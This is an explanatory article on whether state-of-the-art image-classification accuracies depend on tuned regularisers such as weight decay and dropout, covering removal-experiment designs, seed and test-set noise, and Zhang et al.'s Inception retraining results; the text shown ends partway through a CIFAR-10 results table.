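# Do state-of-the-art image-classification results depend on tuned regularisers? What retraining without them shows

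## What a published accuracy figure is made of

Image classification is the task of giving a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "frog". The usual tool is a neural network, a long series of calculations with adjustable numbers, called weights, that start out random. Researchers train the network by running labelled pictures through it in small batches and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch so that the correct labels score higher. They then test it on pictures not used in training. Top-1 accuracy, the figure reported in a published record, is the percentage of these test pictures whose highest-scoring label is correct.

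A published accuracy figure depends on both the network's architecture (its layers, their sizes and how they connect) and its training recipe, which covers everything else that determines the result, from the length of training to the strength of the regularisers. Regularisers are techniques that researchers add to reduce overfitting, which is when a network memorises its training pictures and does worse on new ones. Their strengths are hyperparameters, meaning settings that the experimenter chooses rather than ones the network learns. Researchers usually credit a record to a new architecture, but they also tuned the recipe, usually with the regularisers on. One way to find out how much that tuning contributed is to retrain the network without them.

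### The benchmarks and the record

Most of the experiments use three image datasets. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and split but 100 classes, so it has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

The version of ImageNet behind most quoted accuracies comes from a yearly competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives its size since 2012 as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, in 1,000 classes. The organisers withheld the test labels and scored entrants' predictions on a server. Those labels are still not public, so researchers typically evaluate on the validation set, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer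 Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) notes. An ImageNet accuracy is therefore nearly always a validation accuracy, and nothing prevents a team from choosing its hyperparameters on the same 50,000 images used to score the result.

The labels used to measure accuracy are also flawed. For example, "laptop" and "notebook computer" are separate classes, and Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15 to 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one class. Two networks scored against the same flawed labels can still be compared, but very small differences in accuracy mean less than they seem to.

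A result becomes "state of the art" when it beats the earlier ones on a benchmark like these. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) notes that conference papers often present a win on some benchmark over a collection of results from recent papers. The rival numbers are often copied from older publications, so they reflect whatever training recipes produced them.

An early result on CIFAR-10 shows how much the training recipe alone can change test error. A human expert had carefully tuned a small convolutional network (one whose layers slide small filters across the image) to 18% test error, which matched the published state of the art without altered training images. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) describes an automatic search that chose nine of the network's hyperparameters: the learning rate (which sets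 the size of each weight update), the number of passes through the data, four weight penalties, and three settings for a normalisation step inside the network. The search settled on a learning rate about a hundred times smaller than the expert's. Test error fell to 14.98%, beating the record by more than three points with no new architecture, although a little of the gain might be counted as architectural because the normalisation step is part of the network.

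The three-point gain may be an overestimate. *Hyperband* (2016), a paper on a rival search method, reports a failure to reproduce the 15% even with the optimal hyperparameters, and its own best configuration of the same architecture reached 17.0%. Retuning helped in both cases, by between one and three points.

### Architecture, recipe and noise

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, put the situation into a formula:

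accuracy(model) = f(A, T, N)

A is the architecture, T is the training recipe with its hyperparameters, and N is measurement noise. Noise has two parts. The first is luck in training. The starting weights and the order of the images are random, so the same recipe gives a slightly different network each time. Wightman and colleagues trained one network 100 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes those random choices. Accuracy on the ImageNet validation set averaged 79.72% with a standard deviation of 0.10, and ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%. A team that published only its luckiest run would gain a quarter of a point without improving the method. The second part is selection. When a team tries many settings and keeps the best score, some of that score comes from luck rather than from better settings.

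Suppose now that a new architecture A₂ with recipe T₂ beats an old architecture A₁ with recipe T₁. Leaving noise aside, the gain splits like this:

f(A₂, T₂) − f(A₁, T₁) = [f(A₂, T₂) − f(A₁, T₂)] + [f(A₁, T₂) − f(A₁, T₁)]

The first bracket is the gain from the new architecture under the new recipe, and the second is the gain the new recipe would have given the old architecture. A paper that takes its baseline from an earlier publication reports only f(A₂, T₂) and f(A₁, T₁). Calculating either bracket also requires f(A₁, T₂), the accuracy of the old architecture with the new recipe. The gain could also be split using f(A₂, T₁), the accuracy of the new architecture with the old recipe, but the two splits may not agree.

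Published accuracies for the same architecture can differ by several percentage points. Reported ImageNet accuracies for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015 and the field's standard baseline, ranged from 75.2% to 79.5% before Wightman and colleagues retrained it and reached 80.4%.

Using one recipe for both networks is not quite fair, because the best recipe for A₁ may not be the best for A₂, and a shared recipe can favour whichever network it suits. The ideal comparison would give each architecture its own best recipe, which Wightman and colleagues write as T*(A), but they concede that no one has the time or the computers to find it. They ask instead for a reasonable effort to find a good recipe for the baseline.

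In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed four bad habits of the field. One was failing to identify where gains come from, as when researchers emphasise needless changes to an architecture although the gain comes from hyperparameter tuning. They tentatively put part of the blame on reviewers' taste for technical novelty. Their main evidence was a study of language models by Melis and colleagues, in which a design hardly changed since 1997 outperformed a series of newer ones after proper tuning. Theirs was an opinion paper with chosen examples, and it doesn't estimate how common the habit is. A result about text also doesn't show that the same is true of images.

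### The regularisers

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Take stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plainest training method, which computes the error on a batch of images and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. In the notation of D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, and leaving out the noise from sampling batches, a step with weight decay is

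w(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) · w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t))

where w stands for the weights, L for the training error, ∇L for its gradient, η for the learning rate and λ for the strength of the decay. The original recipe for ResNet-50 had η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. In a plain SGD step those values take one part in 100,000 off each weight. That sounds like nothing, but 100,000 such steps with no gradient pulling the other way would bring a weight down to 37% of its starting value.

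Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training error gives the same step, since the gradient of that penalty is λw. Software libraries often label this L2 penalty "weight decay". Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that the equivalence fails for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step by the size of its past gradients. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) extends the exception to SGD with momentum, where each step carries over part of the last one. A value of λ therefore means little on its own. A later ResNet-50 recipe uses a relative of Adam with λ = 0.05, 500 times the original value, but its learning rate is 0.001, so the product ηλ is only five times larger.

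Dropout sets a randomly chosen share of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton et al., 2012) introduced it with a share of one half. It was meant to stop units from relying on particular other units, since any of them might be dropped. At test time every unit stays on, and its outgoing weights are scaled down to compensate. Srivastava et al. (2014), the fuller paper on the method, gives 0.5 to 0.8 as the typical probability of keeping a hidden unit, so dropout usually removes between a fifth and a half of them.

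Stochastic depth does something similar with whole blocks of layers. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its own input, so training can skip a block at random and pass the input along. Recipes for ResNet-50 use rates of 0.05 to 0.1. Label smoothing changes the target scores. At the common strength of 0.1, the correct class has a target of about 0.9 instead of 1, and the other classes share the rest.

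Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images. A light scheme, common on CIFAR, mirrors images left to right and shifts them by up to 10% of their size. Heavier schemes add rotation, rescaling, and changes in contrast and brightness.

Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to a fixed mean and variance over each batch of images. It has no strength setting, but its statistics depend on the batch size, typically 128 on CIFAR and 256 in the original ImageNet recipe for ResNet-50. Its main purpose is to make training faster and steadier, though it also tends to reduce overfitting. Because it is a layer, it still belongs to A rather than T.

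### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Researchers distinguish explicit regularisation, which somebody adds on purpose, from implicit regularisation, which is a side effect of something else, as with batch normalisation. They disagree about where the line runs. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) counts weight decay, dropout and data augmentation as explicit, and SGD itself, batch normalisation and early stopping (ending training before the fit is complete) as implicit. It concludes that explicit regularisation may help a network on new images but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on them.

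Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, object to including augmentation on that list. They define an explicit regulariser as a technique that is designed solely to constrain a model's effective capacity (roughly, the range of patterns it can learn to fit in practice) and that experimenters can easily add or remove. Weight decay and dropout meet this definition, but they argue that augmentation does not, because it acts on the data and leaves the model's capacity intact.

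They support this with a standard bound from learning theory. With probability 1 − δ, the gap between error on training data and error on new data is at most

R(H) + O(√(ln(1/δ) / n))

where R(H) measures how rich the set H of learnable functions is and n is the number of training examples. Weight decay tries to lower the first term by shrinking H. Augmentation acts more like an increase in n. Only "more like", because altered copies of one photograph are not independent examples, and Hernández-García and König admit that a formal treatment is hard.

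The distinction is unclear in other places too. The same paper cites a 1995 proof that an L2 penalty is equivalent, for small noise and squared error, to training on noisy copies of the data, and it cites work that treats dropout as a crude form of augmentation. If so, these regularisers differ from augmentation in degree, or in how much knowledge about images goes into them. D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser. In their experiments, networks with the same final training error and overall weight size performed differently on test images, depending on the learning rate earlier in training. They conclude that weight decay helps by changing the course of training.

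The definition of explicit regularisation determines what a removal experiment removes. When Zhang and colleagues trained the Inception network without explicit regularisation, they turned off data augmentation along with the other regularisers. Hernández-García and König did not count augmentation as explicit regularisation, so they kept the flips and shifts when they retrained All-CNN, Wide ResNet and DenseNet "without explicit regularisation".

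### Tuning around a regulariser

Switching a regulariser off takes one line of code. The trouble is that the other settings date from when it was on.

Dropout is the clearest example, because Srivastava and colleagues published the adjustments as advice. If a layer works best with n units without dropout, it should have at least n/p units when dropout keeps each one with probability p, so at p = 0.5 the layer doubles in width. Dropout makes the gradients noisy, so the learning rate should be 10 to 100 times the one that suits an ordinary network, and momentum should rise from about 0.9 to between 0.95 and 0.99. Training takes two to three times as long. If dropout is later removed from a network tuned this way at p = 0.5, the network is twice as wide as it needs to be and its learning rate is still the one chosen for dropout. Width is part of the architecture, so the recipe has also affected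 A.

The best weight decay also depends on other training settings. Loshchilov and Hutter trained a 26-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 across a grid of learning rates and L2 strengths (λ). With SGD, the best results lay along a diagonal of the grid, so changing either setting alone from a good point made the results worse, while changing both together could still improve them. Setting λ to zero without retuning the learning rate is the largest possible reduction in one setting alone. They also found that the best weight decay gets smaller as training gets longer, so a λ chosen for one training length is not the best for another.

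Sometimes researchers tune everything at once. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (2015) describes a single search over learning rate, momentum, weight decay, dropout rates, the spread of the starting weights and the limits of the augmentation. It reached test errors of 6.37% on CIFAR-10 and 27.4% on CIFAR-100. Such a search selects settings as a combination, so there is no reason to expect that the rest would still be good choices if one were removed.

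Hernández-García and König removed weight decay and dropout but kept the published hyperparameters, a setup they call "clearly suboptimal" for the modified networks. If a network does worse in this setup, it may have needed the regulariser, or it may only have needed a different learning rate.

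## How to design a removal experiment, and how large a difference counts

To find out whether a network needed its regulariser or only a different learning rate, an experimenter has to search for new settings after removing the regulariser. That search can take dozens or hundreds of training runs. Other designs need fewer runs but estimate slightly different things.

### Four designs

The training recipe T consists of the regulariser strengths, λ, and all other settings, h. Let f(A, h, λ) be the accuracy of architecture A trained with those settings, averaged over random seeds. The published settings are h₀ and λ₀, and λ = 0 means the regularisers are off.

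Frozen removal switches the regularisers off and leaves the rest alone. It measures

f(A, h₀, λ₀) − f(A, h₀, 0)

Retuned removal adds a new search over h with the regularisers off, and ideally a fresh search with them on as well:

[max over h and λ of f(A, h, λ)] − [max over h of f(A, h, 0)]

The best accuracy over all values of h is at least as high as the accuracy at h₀, so frozen removal can only understate what the network can do without its regularisers. If the published settings were close to the best available, it also overstates how much of the published accuracy depends on the regularisers. If frozen removal barely lowers accuracy, that is good evidence that the network can do well without them, because it would do at least as well after retuning. A large drop is ambiguous, because retuning might recover some of the lost accuracy.

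The other two designs compare architectures. With equal tuning budgets, each architecture gets its own search of n trials, and the experimenter compares the best accuracy expected from each search. With a full grid, the experimenter trains every architecture with every recipe on a list and reports every result, f(A₁, T₁), f(A₁, T₂) and so on. A grid includes the result that published comparisons leave out, the old architecture trained with the new recipe. It can also show that the better architecture depends on the recipe, as Wightman and colleagues found when they crossed ResNet-50 and the vision transformer DeiT-S with a recipe optimised for each. But a grid finds an architecture's best accuracy only if the list includes a good recipe for it.

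### An invented example

Suppose a team trains two networks, Old and New, at three learning rates, with weight decay on and off. These accuracies are made up:

| Network and weight decay | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, on | 93.2 | 94.0 | 93.5 |
| Old, off | 92.1 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| New, on | 94.0 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| New, off | 90.9 | 92.4 | 94.2 |

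The published comparison uses a learning rate of 0.1 with weight decay on, and New wins by 1.0 point. Frozen removal turns weight decay off and keeps the learning rate at 0.1. New falls by 2.6 points to 92.4% and Old by 1.4 points to 92.6%, so New is now 0.2 points behind, and a reader might conclude that the record came from weight decay. Retuned removal also raises the learning rate to 0.2 for both networks. New then reaches 94.2% and Old 93.3%, so New leads by 0.9 points, almost its original margin. A learning rate that no longer suited New caused 1.8 points of its 2.6-point drop.

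The table also covers every combination of the two architectures and six recipes. New ranges from 1.0 points ahead to 1.2 points behind, and each network does better under three of the recipes. An experimenter who trained both networks with only one recipe could therefore have found either one better.

Freezing the settings causes the opposite error when the regularisers stay on and something else changes. Suppose the team trains Old on half the images and gets 88.0% with the published weight decay, 88.4% without it, and 88.9% with twice the published strength. Weight decay still helps by half a point, but the published λ₀ is too weak for the smaller dataset and makes it look harmful. In symbols, f(A, h₀, λ₀) ≤ max_λ f(A, h₀, λ) on the new data, so fixing λ at λ₀ can understate the regularised network's accuracy.

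The best weight decay depends on the amount of data. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) describes language models trained on a quarter, a half and all of a dataset, for about four passes each, with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The best weight decay, λ, fell sharply as the dataset grew. Weight decay alone would shrink a weight to 37% of its size in about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate. At the best λ, this time stayed fairly stable when measured in passes through the data. A larger dataset has more steps per pass at the same batch size, so λ has to fall to keep that time constant. By this rule, half the data needs about twice the weight decay.

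The best weight decay may even depend on the loss function. In Wightman and colleagues' ResNet-50 runs at a learning rate of 0.005, it was 0.02 with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and 0.05, the largest value they tried, with the usual loss. This is weak evidence, since they ran each setting once and neighbouring values differed by only about 0.1 points.

### What full tuning would guarantee

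Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, made an argument that also applies to regularisers. If one optimiser can imitate another, it can't do worse once both are tuned enough. For example, momentum becomes plain SGD when its momentum coefficient is zero, so well-tuned momentum should never do worse than well-tuned SGD. They tested this on image and language tasks with 10 to 100 trials per search, and the more general optimiser never did worse, to within the error bars.

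A recipe with weight decay includes λ = 0 as a special case, so if the search over λ was complete, removing weight decay can't improve the accuracy that the search was maximising. If a network does better without it, either the difference is noise or λ₀ was a poor choice for that network and dataset. However, searches often choose λ on a logarithmic scale, which can get close to zero but never includes it.

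The guarantee also doesn't say how much tuning is enough, and the cost grows with every setting in the search.

### Tuning budgets and search ranges

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the best accuracy to expect from n trials, for a range of values of n. Suppose the experimenter draws settings at random, and V is the accuracy of one trial. The chance that all n trials score v or less is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. The expected best is therefore

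Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all the accuracies that occur. The experimenter can estimate these probabilities from trials already run, so the calculation requires no extra training.

In the invented example with weight decay off, the expected best accuracies are:

| Trials | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.67 | 92.50 |
| 2 | 92.93 | 93.23 |
| 3 | 93.07 | 93.61 |
| Unlimited | 93.30 | 94.20 |

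Old does better with one trial, and New does better with two or more. Dodge and colleagues found a real example of this in classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They ran 50 trials each for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and a convolutional network. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten trials, and the convolutional network did better with more.

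Their definition of a model that needs its own search includes ablations, which are versions of a network with some component removed, such as a network without weight decay. In frozen removal, that network gets one trial, at settings chosen for a different version.

When two versions of a network have unequal tuning budgets, the result stands if the version with the smaller budget wins, because more tuning would only increase its lead. If the version with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the model, the budget or both. A regularised network usually has the larger budget, since its inventors tuned it. So if an unregularised network matches it after little tuning, that suggests the regulariser isn't needed, but an unregularised network that loses by a percentage point may just need more trials.

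Equal trial counts don't make the comparison completely fair. Dodge and colleagues concede that there may be no simple way to do so, because past experience has narrowed the search ranges for familiar models, and nobody can count that experience as trials. The usual ranges for learning rates come largely from training with regularisers on. Dodge and colleagues also found that, in a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the search ranges. They didn't survey image classification.

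*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimator is biased and tends to err on the low side, and derived an unbiased alternative. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. For a removal experiment, the choice of estimator probably matters less than reporting a curve at all.

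The range of settings searched can also affect which method performs best. Choi and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, as in the original, Adam and a related optimiser had higher test error than SGD and momentum. When they also tuned momentum and ε, a small constant inside Adam, all four optimisers reached nearly the same error. Most researchers leave ε at its default of 0.00000001. In Choi and colleagues' main experiments, the best values spanned ten orders of magnitude, and the best for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a variant of Adam, was 9,475. That run reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the best published result with standard image processing.

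They concluded that the search space might be the single most important explanation for published optimiser rankings. They also suspected, but did not test, that optimiser comparisons depend on tuning "perhaps far more than we are used to with comparisons between model architectures".

A wider search range isn't always better, though. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) also finds that the search space has a large effect, but two of its optimisers probably did worse because their ranges were too wide. Their good settings varied so much between tasks that the ranges also included many bad settings, which random trials landed on. An unregularised network could have the same problem if nobody knows roughly where its good settings are.

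### Two studies from 2026

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) offers evidence on how far tuning one regulariser can move a gap between architectures. The study compared a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers. Both were trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97, using 20% of the 9,409 possible pairs. In this kind of task, a network can memorise its training pairs early and then, many thousands of steps later, quite suddenly get the other pairs right, which researchers call grokking. Manir and Rupa measured the delay between 99% accuracy on the training pairs and 99% on the rest.

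At the settings they first treated as standard, the average delay over five seeds was 45,600 steps for the MLP and 50,800 for the Transformer, a ratio of 1.11. When they chose the best weight decay for each architecture separately, the MLP's delay fell to 26,800 steps, the Transformer's stayed at 50,800, and the ratio rose to 1.90.

Manir and Rupa attribute the small first gap to a poor choice of weight decay for the Transformer, but their averages don't fit this explanation. Correcting a badly tuned Transformer would have narrowed the gap, whereas the gap grew because the MLP got faster. The Transformer's new weight decay looked much better in a first screening, with a mean delay of 24,000 steps over three seeds, but the improvement didn't persist over five. The delays also varied so much (a standard deviation of 38,745 steps) that the final difference between the architectures is only about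 1.4 times its standard error. The MLP's improvement, by contrast, is about five times its standard error.

This work measured speed rather than accuracy, and the task was not image classification. The MLP was trained with SGD and the Transformer with AdamW, so the ratio reflects the difference in optimiser as well as architecture. It is still a useful warning, because the measured gap went from 11% to 90% without any change to either network.

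*Systematic Evaluation of Learning Rate Scheduling Strategies Across Heterogeneous Architectures* (Mateen, Timofte and Ignatov, July 2026) is closer to the topic but harder to interpret. The researchers trained 3,938 variants of 30 architectures on CIFAR-10, once each and for only five passes through the data. They varied how the learning rate changed during training and tried seven strengths of weight decay, including zero. Zero weight decay had the lowest mean accuracy, 52.29%, compared with 53.76 to 55.79% for the other six strengths, but also the highest accuracy in a single run, 86.45%.

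Group sizes could explain why the best run had no weight decay, even though runs without it had the lowest mean score. The mean over all variants was 52.52%, only 0.23 points above the mean for zero weight decay. Every other group averaged at least 1.47 points above the zero-decay mean, so those groups can't have made up more than about 16% of the runs. That leaves roughly 3,300 or more runs without weight decay and some 600 shared among the other six strengths. The best of 3,300 runs has an advantage over the best of about 100, yet it beat the best run at λ = 0.001 by only 0.10 points.

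The low mean isn't strong evidence for weight decay either, because the groups may contain different mixtures of architectures. Mateen and colleagues note that the groups are unequal in size and that they ran no significance test, and they don't attribute the differences to weight decay. They also kept the base learning rate at 0.01 and dropout at 0.2 throughout, so in those respects the study resembles frozen removal.

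### Luck in training

The four designs compare accuracies averaged over seeds, but a real experiment has only a handful of runs. Across Wightman and colleagues' 100 runs of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.10 × √2 = 0.14 points. Two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 0.28 points about once in 20 comparisons. Averaging five runs on each side of the comparison lowers that threshold to about 0.12 points.

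Reporting only the best run raises the reported accuracy by a predictable amount. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 5 runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 is 1.54 above, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. For ResNet-50, these differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.25 points. The actual best of the 100 runs was 0.26 points above the mean.

The lucky runs mostly did not produce better networks. Wightman and colleagues also tested their 100 networks on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new images introduced in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). The two test sets had different best seeds, and the seed that stood out on ImageNet-V2 was average on the usual images.

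*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) examined this on a much larger scale, with 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs at each of several training lengths. With 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and some runs exceeded 95%. Jordan split the test images in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. Those runs were only 0.02 points better than average on the second half. After correcting for the limited number of test images, Jordan estimated that the variance in true quality was about 20 times smaller than the variance in test scores, or a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points.

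Very short training is an exception in Jordan's data, since lucky runs of four passes tended to stay ahead on new images. This may depend more on how well the training has converged than on its length. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes 10,000 runs of a highly optimised recipe that takes at most 20 passes. The variance in true quality across those runs was still at least five times smaller than the variance in test scores.

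### Luck in the test images

Averaging over seeds leaves another source of error, which is that the test images are themselves a sample. For a network with true accuracy p and n test images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 10,000 test images, as in CIFAR, the binomial standard error is 0.22 percentage points at 95% accuracy and 0.42 points at 77%. The margins of error at 95% confidence are ±0.43 and ±0.82 points. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the margin at 77% accuracy falls to ±0.37 points.

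These margins apply to one network's accuracy on new images of the same kind. Comparing two networks on the same test images is usually more precise, because both tend to fail on the same hard ones. If d is the share of images that exactly one of the two gets right, the standard error of a small difference is about √(d/n). For two networks near 95% accuracy, with d = 4% and n = 10,000, the margin for their difference is ±0.39 points, compared with ±0.60 if the scores are treated as independent. Calculating d requires both networks' predictions for every image, which a table of accuracies doesn't contain.

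Using more seeds reduces only part of this error. At Jordan's accuracy of 94.42%, the formula gives 0.23 points, while variation between seeds alone would give 0.15 points. Because variances add, about √(0.23² − 0.15²) = 0.17 points remain however many times the experimenter retrains.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports experiments in which resampling the data caused more variation in results than any other source, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as changing the starting weights. If a team searches once and then retrains the model with the best settings on five seeds, its error bars leave out the variation from both the data sample and the search.

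In a removal experiment, a drop of 0.2 points in a single CIFAR-10 run is very weak evidence that the regulariser matters, because two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 0.4 points about once in 20 comparisons. A drop of a full point is too large to be explained by variation between runs, so the next thing to check is whether the remaining settings suited the network.

### Tuning on the test set

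If the published settings were tuned on the test set, part of their score may come from lucky selection. A run that removes the regulariser and keeps the other settings fixed gets only one untuned attempt, so some of the apparent drop in score could come from that selection, even if the regulariser did nothing.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (October 2026) measured how much choosing hyperparameters on the test set raises the test score. They pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested eight networks, including several ResNets. In each of 30 rounds per network, they drew a new training set from the pool and split the remaining images into validation and test sets of about 11,000 each. They then trained the network with 30 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum, training length and seed, for a total of 7,200 training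 runs across all networks and rounds. In each round, they compared the test scores of the trained network that did best on the validation set and the one that did best on the test set.

Picking settings on the test set raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the network. The run-to-run standard deviation, which includes the effect of new data splits, was 0.21 to 0.29 points. In 48% of the rounds there was no gain, almost always because both methods led to the same settings. When Fregonara and colleagues scored the chosen networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 images, the advantage disappeared, with 86.12% accuracy for the networks picked on the test set and 86.16% for the others.

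They also estimated how much each setting contributed to the gap. The learning rate accounted for 30% of the total importance, weight decay for 22% and the seed for 16%, with training length and momentum making up the rest. Tuning on the test set therefore inflates accuracy through more than the choice of a lucky seed. These percentages are shares of that small inflation and don't measure how much weight decay contributes to accuracy itself.

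An inflation of 0.1 or 0.2 points is smaller than the noise in a single run, but unlike noise it doesn't average out over repeated runs. It could account for a small drop after frozen removal, but not for a drop of one or two points. The estimate comes from a random search with 30 trials. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that tuning by hand, or with methods that learn from earlier trials, could inflate scores more, and years of work on one benchmark resembles that kind of tuning more than it resembles a short random search.

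Their eight networks finished in the same order under both methods. They acknowledge that this is a weak test, because most of the CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for tuning to reorder them. Even when they gave only one network the advantage of test-set tuning, just one of the eight moved up.

Recht and colleagues provide broader evidence on rankings by rescoring about a decade of published models on new test images. They followed the original procedures to collect 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 (the CIFAR-10.1 set) and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. This suggests that years of tuning on the old test images did not produce most of the progress, since later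 models would then have lost some of their lead on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attribute the falls in accuracy mainly to the new images being slightly harder.

So the large gains on these benchmarks were probably real improvements in classifying images. They may have come from better training recipes rather than architecture, since gains from either would carry over to new images equally well. Recht and colleagues also can't rule out that all models' scores were inflated by the same amount. And their new test sets are too small to confirm the ranking of models with similar scores. The top two ImageNet models had differed by a few tenths of a point or less on the old images, and with 10,000 new images the margin on each score was about ±0.9 points.

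## Inception trained with its regularisers switched off

Zhang and colleagues ran the best-known removal experiment to explain why large neural networks do well on new images when they have enough weights to memorise the whole training set. One common answer was that regularisers prevent this memorisation, so the team switched the regularisers off and retrained the networks.

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" used Inception V3 on ImageNet. Inception V3 is a convolutional network from Google that had set a record at the end of 2015. On CIFAR-10 the paper used four smaller networks: a cut-down Inception, a cut-down AlexNet (the full version won the ImageNet competition in 2012), and two multilayer perceptrons, one with a single hidden layer of 512 units and the other with three. Each of the four has between 1.2 and 1.8 million weights and was trained on 50,000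 images.

Zhang and colleagues switched three components on and off: data augmentation, weight decay and, in Inception V3 only, dropout. They did not vary label smoothing or the auxiliary classifier, a small extra output partway through the network. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which introduced Inception V3, describes both as regularisers. If the TensorFlow code that Zhang and colleagues reused had them on, the "unregularised" network still had some regularisation.

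For CIFAR-10, the paper gives one starting learning rate per network, 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the rest. It mentions no retuning after a regulariser is switched off on either dataset, so the results show the effect of removing a regulariser while keeping the other hyperparameters fixed. It reports a single accuracy for each configuration, with no spread over seeds.

### ImageNet

These are the results for Inception V3, in percent. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the five labels the network scores highest.

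| Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training top-1 | Test top-1 | Best test top-1 during training | Test top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 92.18 | 77.84 | not given | 93.92 |
| on | off | off | 92.33 | 72.95 | not given | 90.43 |
| off | off | on | 90.60 | 67.18 | 72.57 | 86.44 |
| off | off | off | 99.53 | 59.80 | 63.16 | 80.38 |

Switching off augmentation, dropout and weight decay lowered accuracy by 18.0 points. Switching off only dropout and weight decay lowered it by 4.9 points, which is the relevant figure for anyone who doesn't count augmentation as explicit regularisation.

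Augmentation, dropout and weight decay can be switched on or off in eight combinations, and the table covers four. These four don't show the separate effects of dropout and weight decay when augmentation is on. The regularisers' effects do overlap, because weight decay alone added 7.4 points without augmentation, more than weight decay and dropout together added on top of augmentation. The gain from weight decay is therefore not fixed, even in this one network.

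The frozen settings don't seem to have suited the stripped network. In the "best during training" column, accuracy without any regularisers peaked at 63.16%, then fell by 3.4 points as training continued. With weight decay alone, it fell by 5.4 points. Zhang and colleagues say only that early stopping could "potentially" help, because they found the peaks on the same images they used for scoring. They are right to be cautious, but the margin of error with 50,000 images is only about 0.4 points, so lucky selection probably doesn't explain drops this large. Nearly a fifth of the 18-point loss therefore seems to come from training for too long.

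The peaks also weaken one of the paper's side conclusions, that augmentation is "significantly more powerful" than weight decay. That conclusion is based on accuracies of 72.95% with augmentation alone and 67.18% with weight decay alone, but the network with weight decay alone peaked at 72.57%.

A better learning rate might have recovered more. *A disciplined approach to neural network hyper-parameters* (2018) describes ImageNet runs of only 20 passes in which the learning rate climbed from 0.05 to 1.0 and then fell almost to zero. Rates that high required less weight decay, and the combination converged faster and to a higher accuracy than the standard recipe it was compared with. But Inception-ResNet-v2, a larger relative of Inception V3, reached only 74.0% in its best run, about six points below its published accuracy. So these runs don't show that a network without weight decay can match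 a record.

### CIFAR-10

The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, with random cropping as the augmentation. The last column gives training accuracy after Zhang and colleagues replaced every label with a random one.

| Network | Cropping and weight decay | Cropping only | Weight decay only | Neither | Random labels, training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 | 100.0 |
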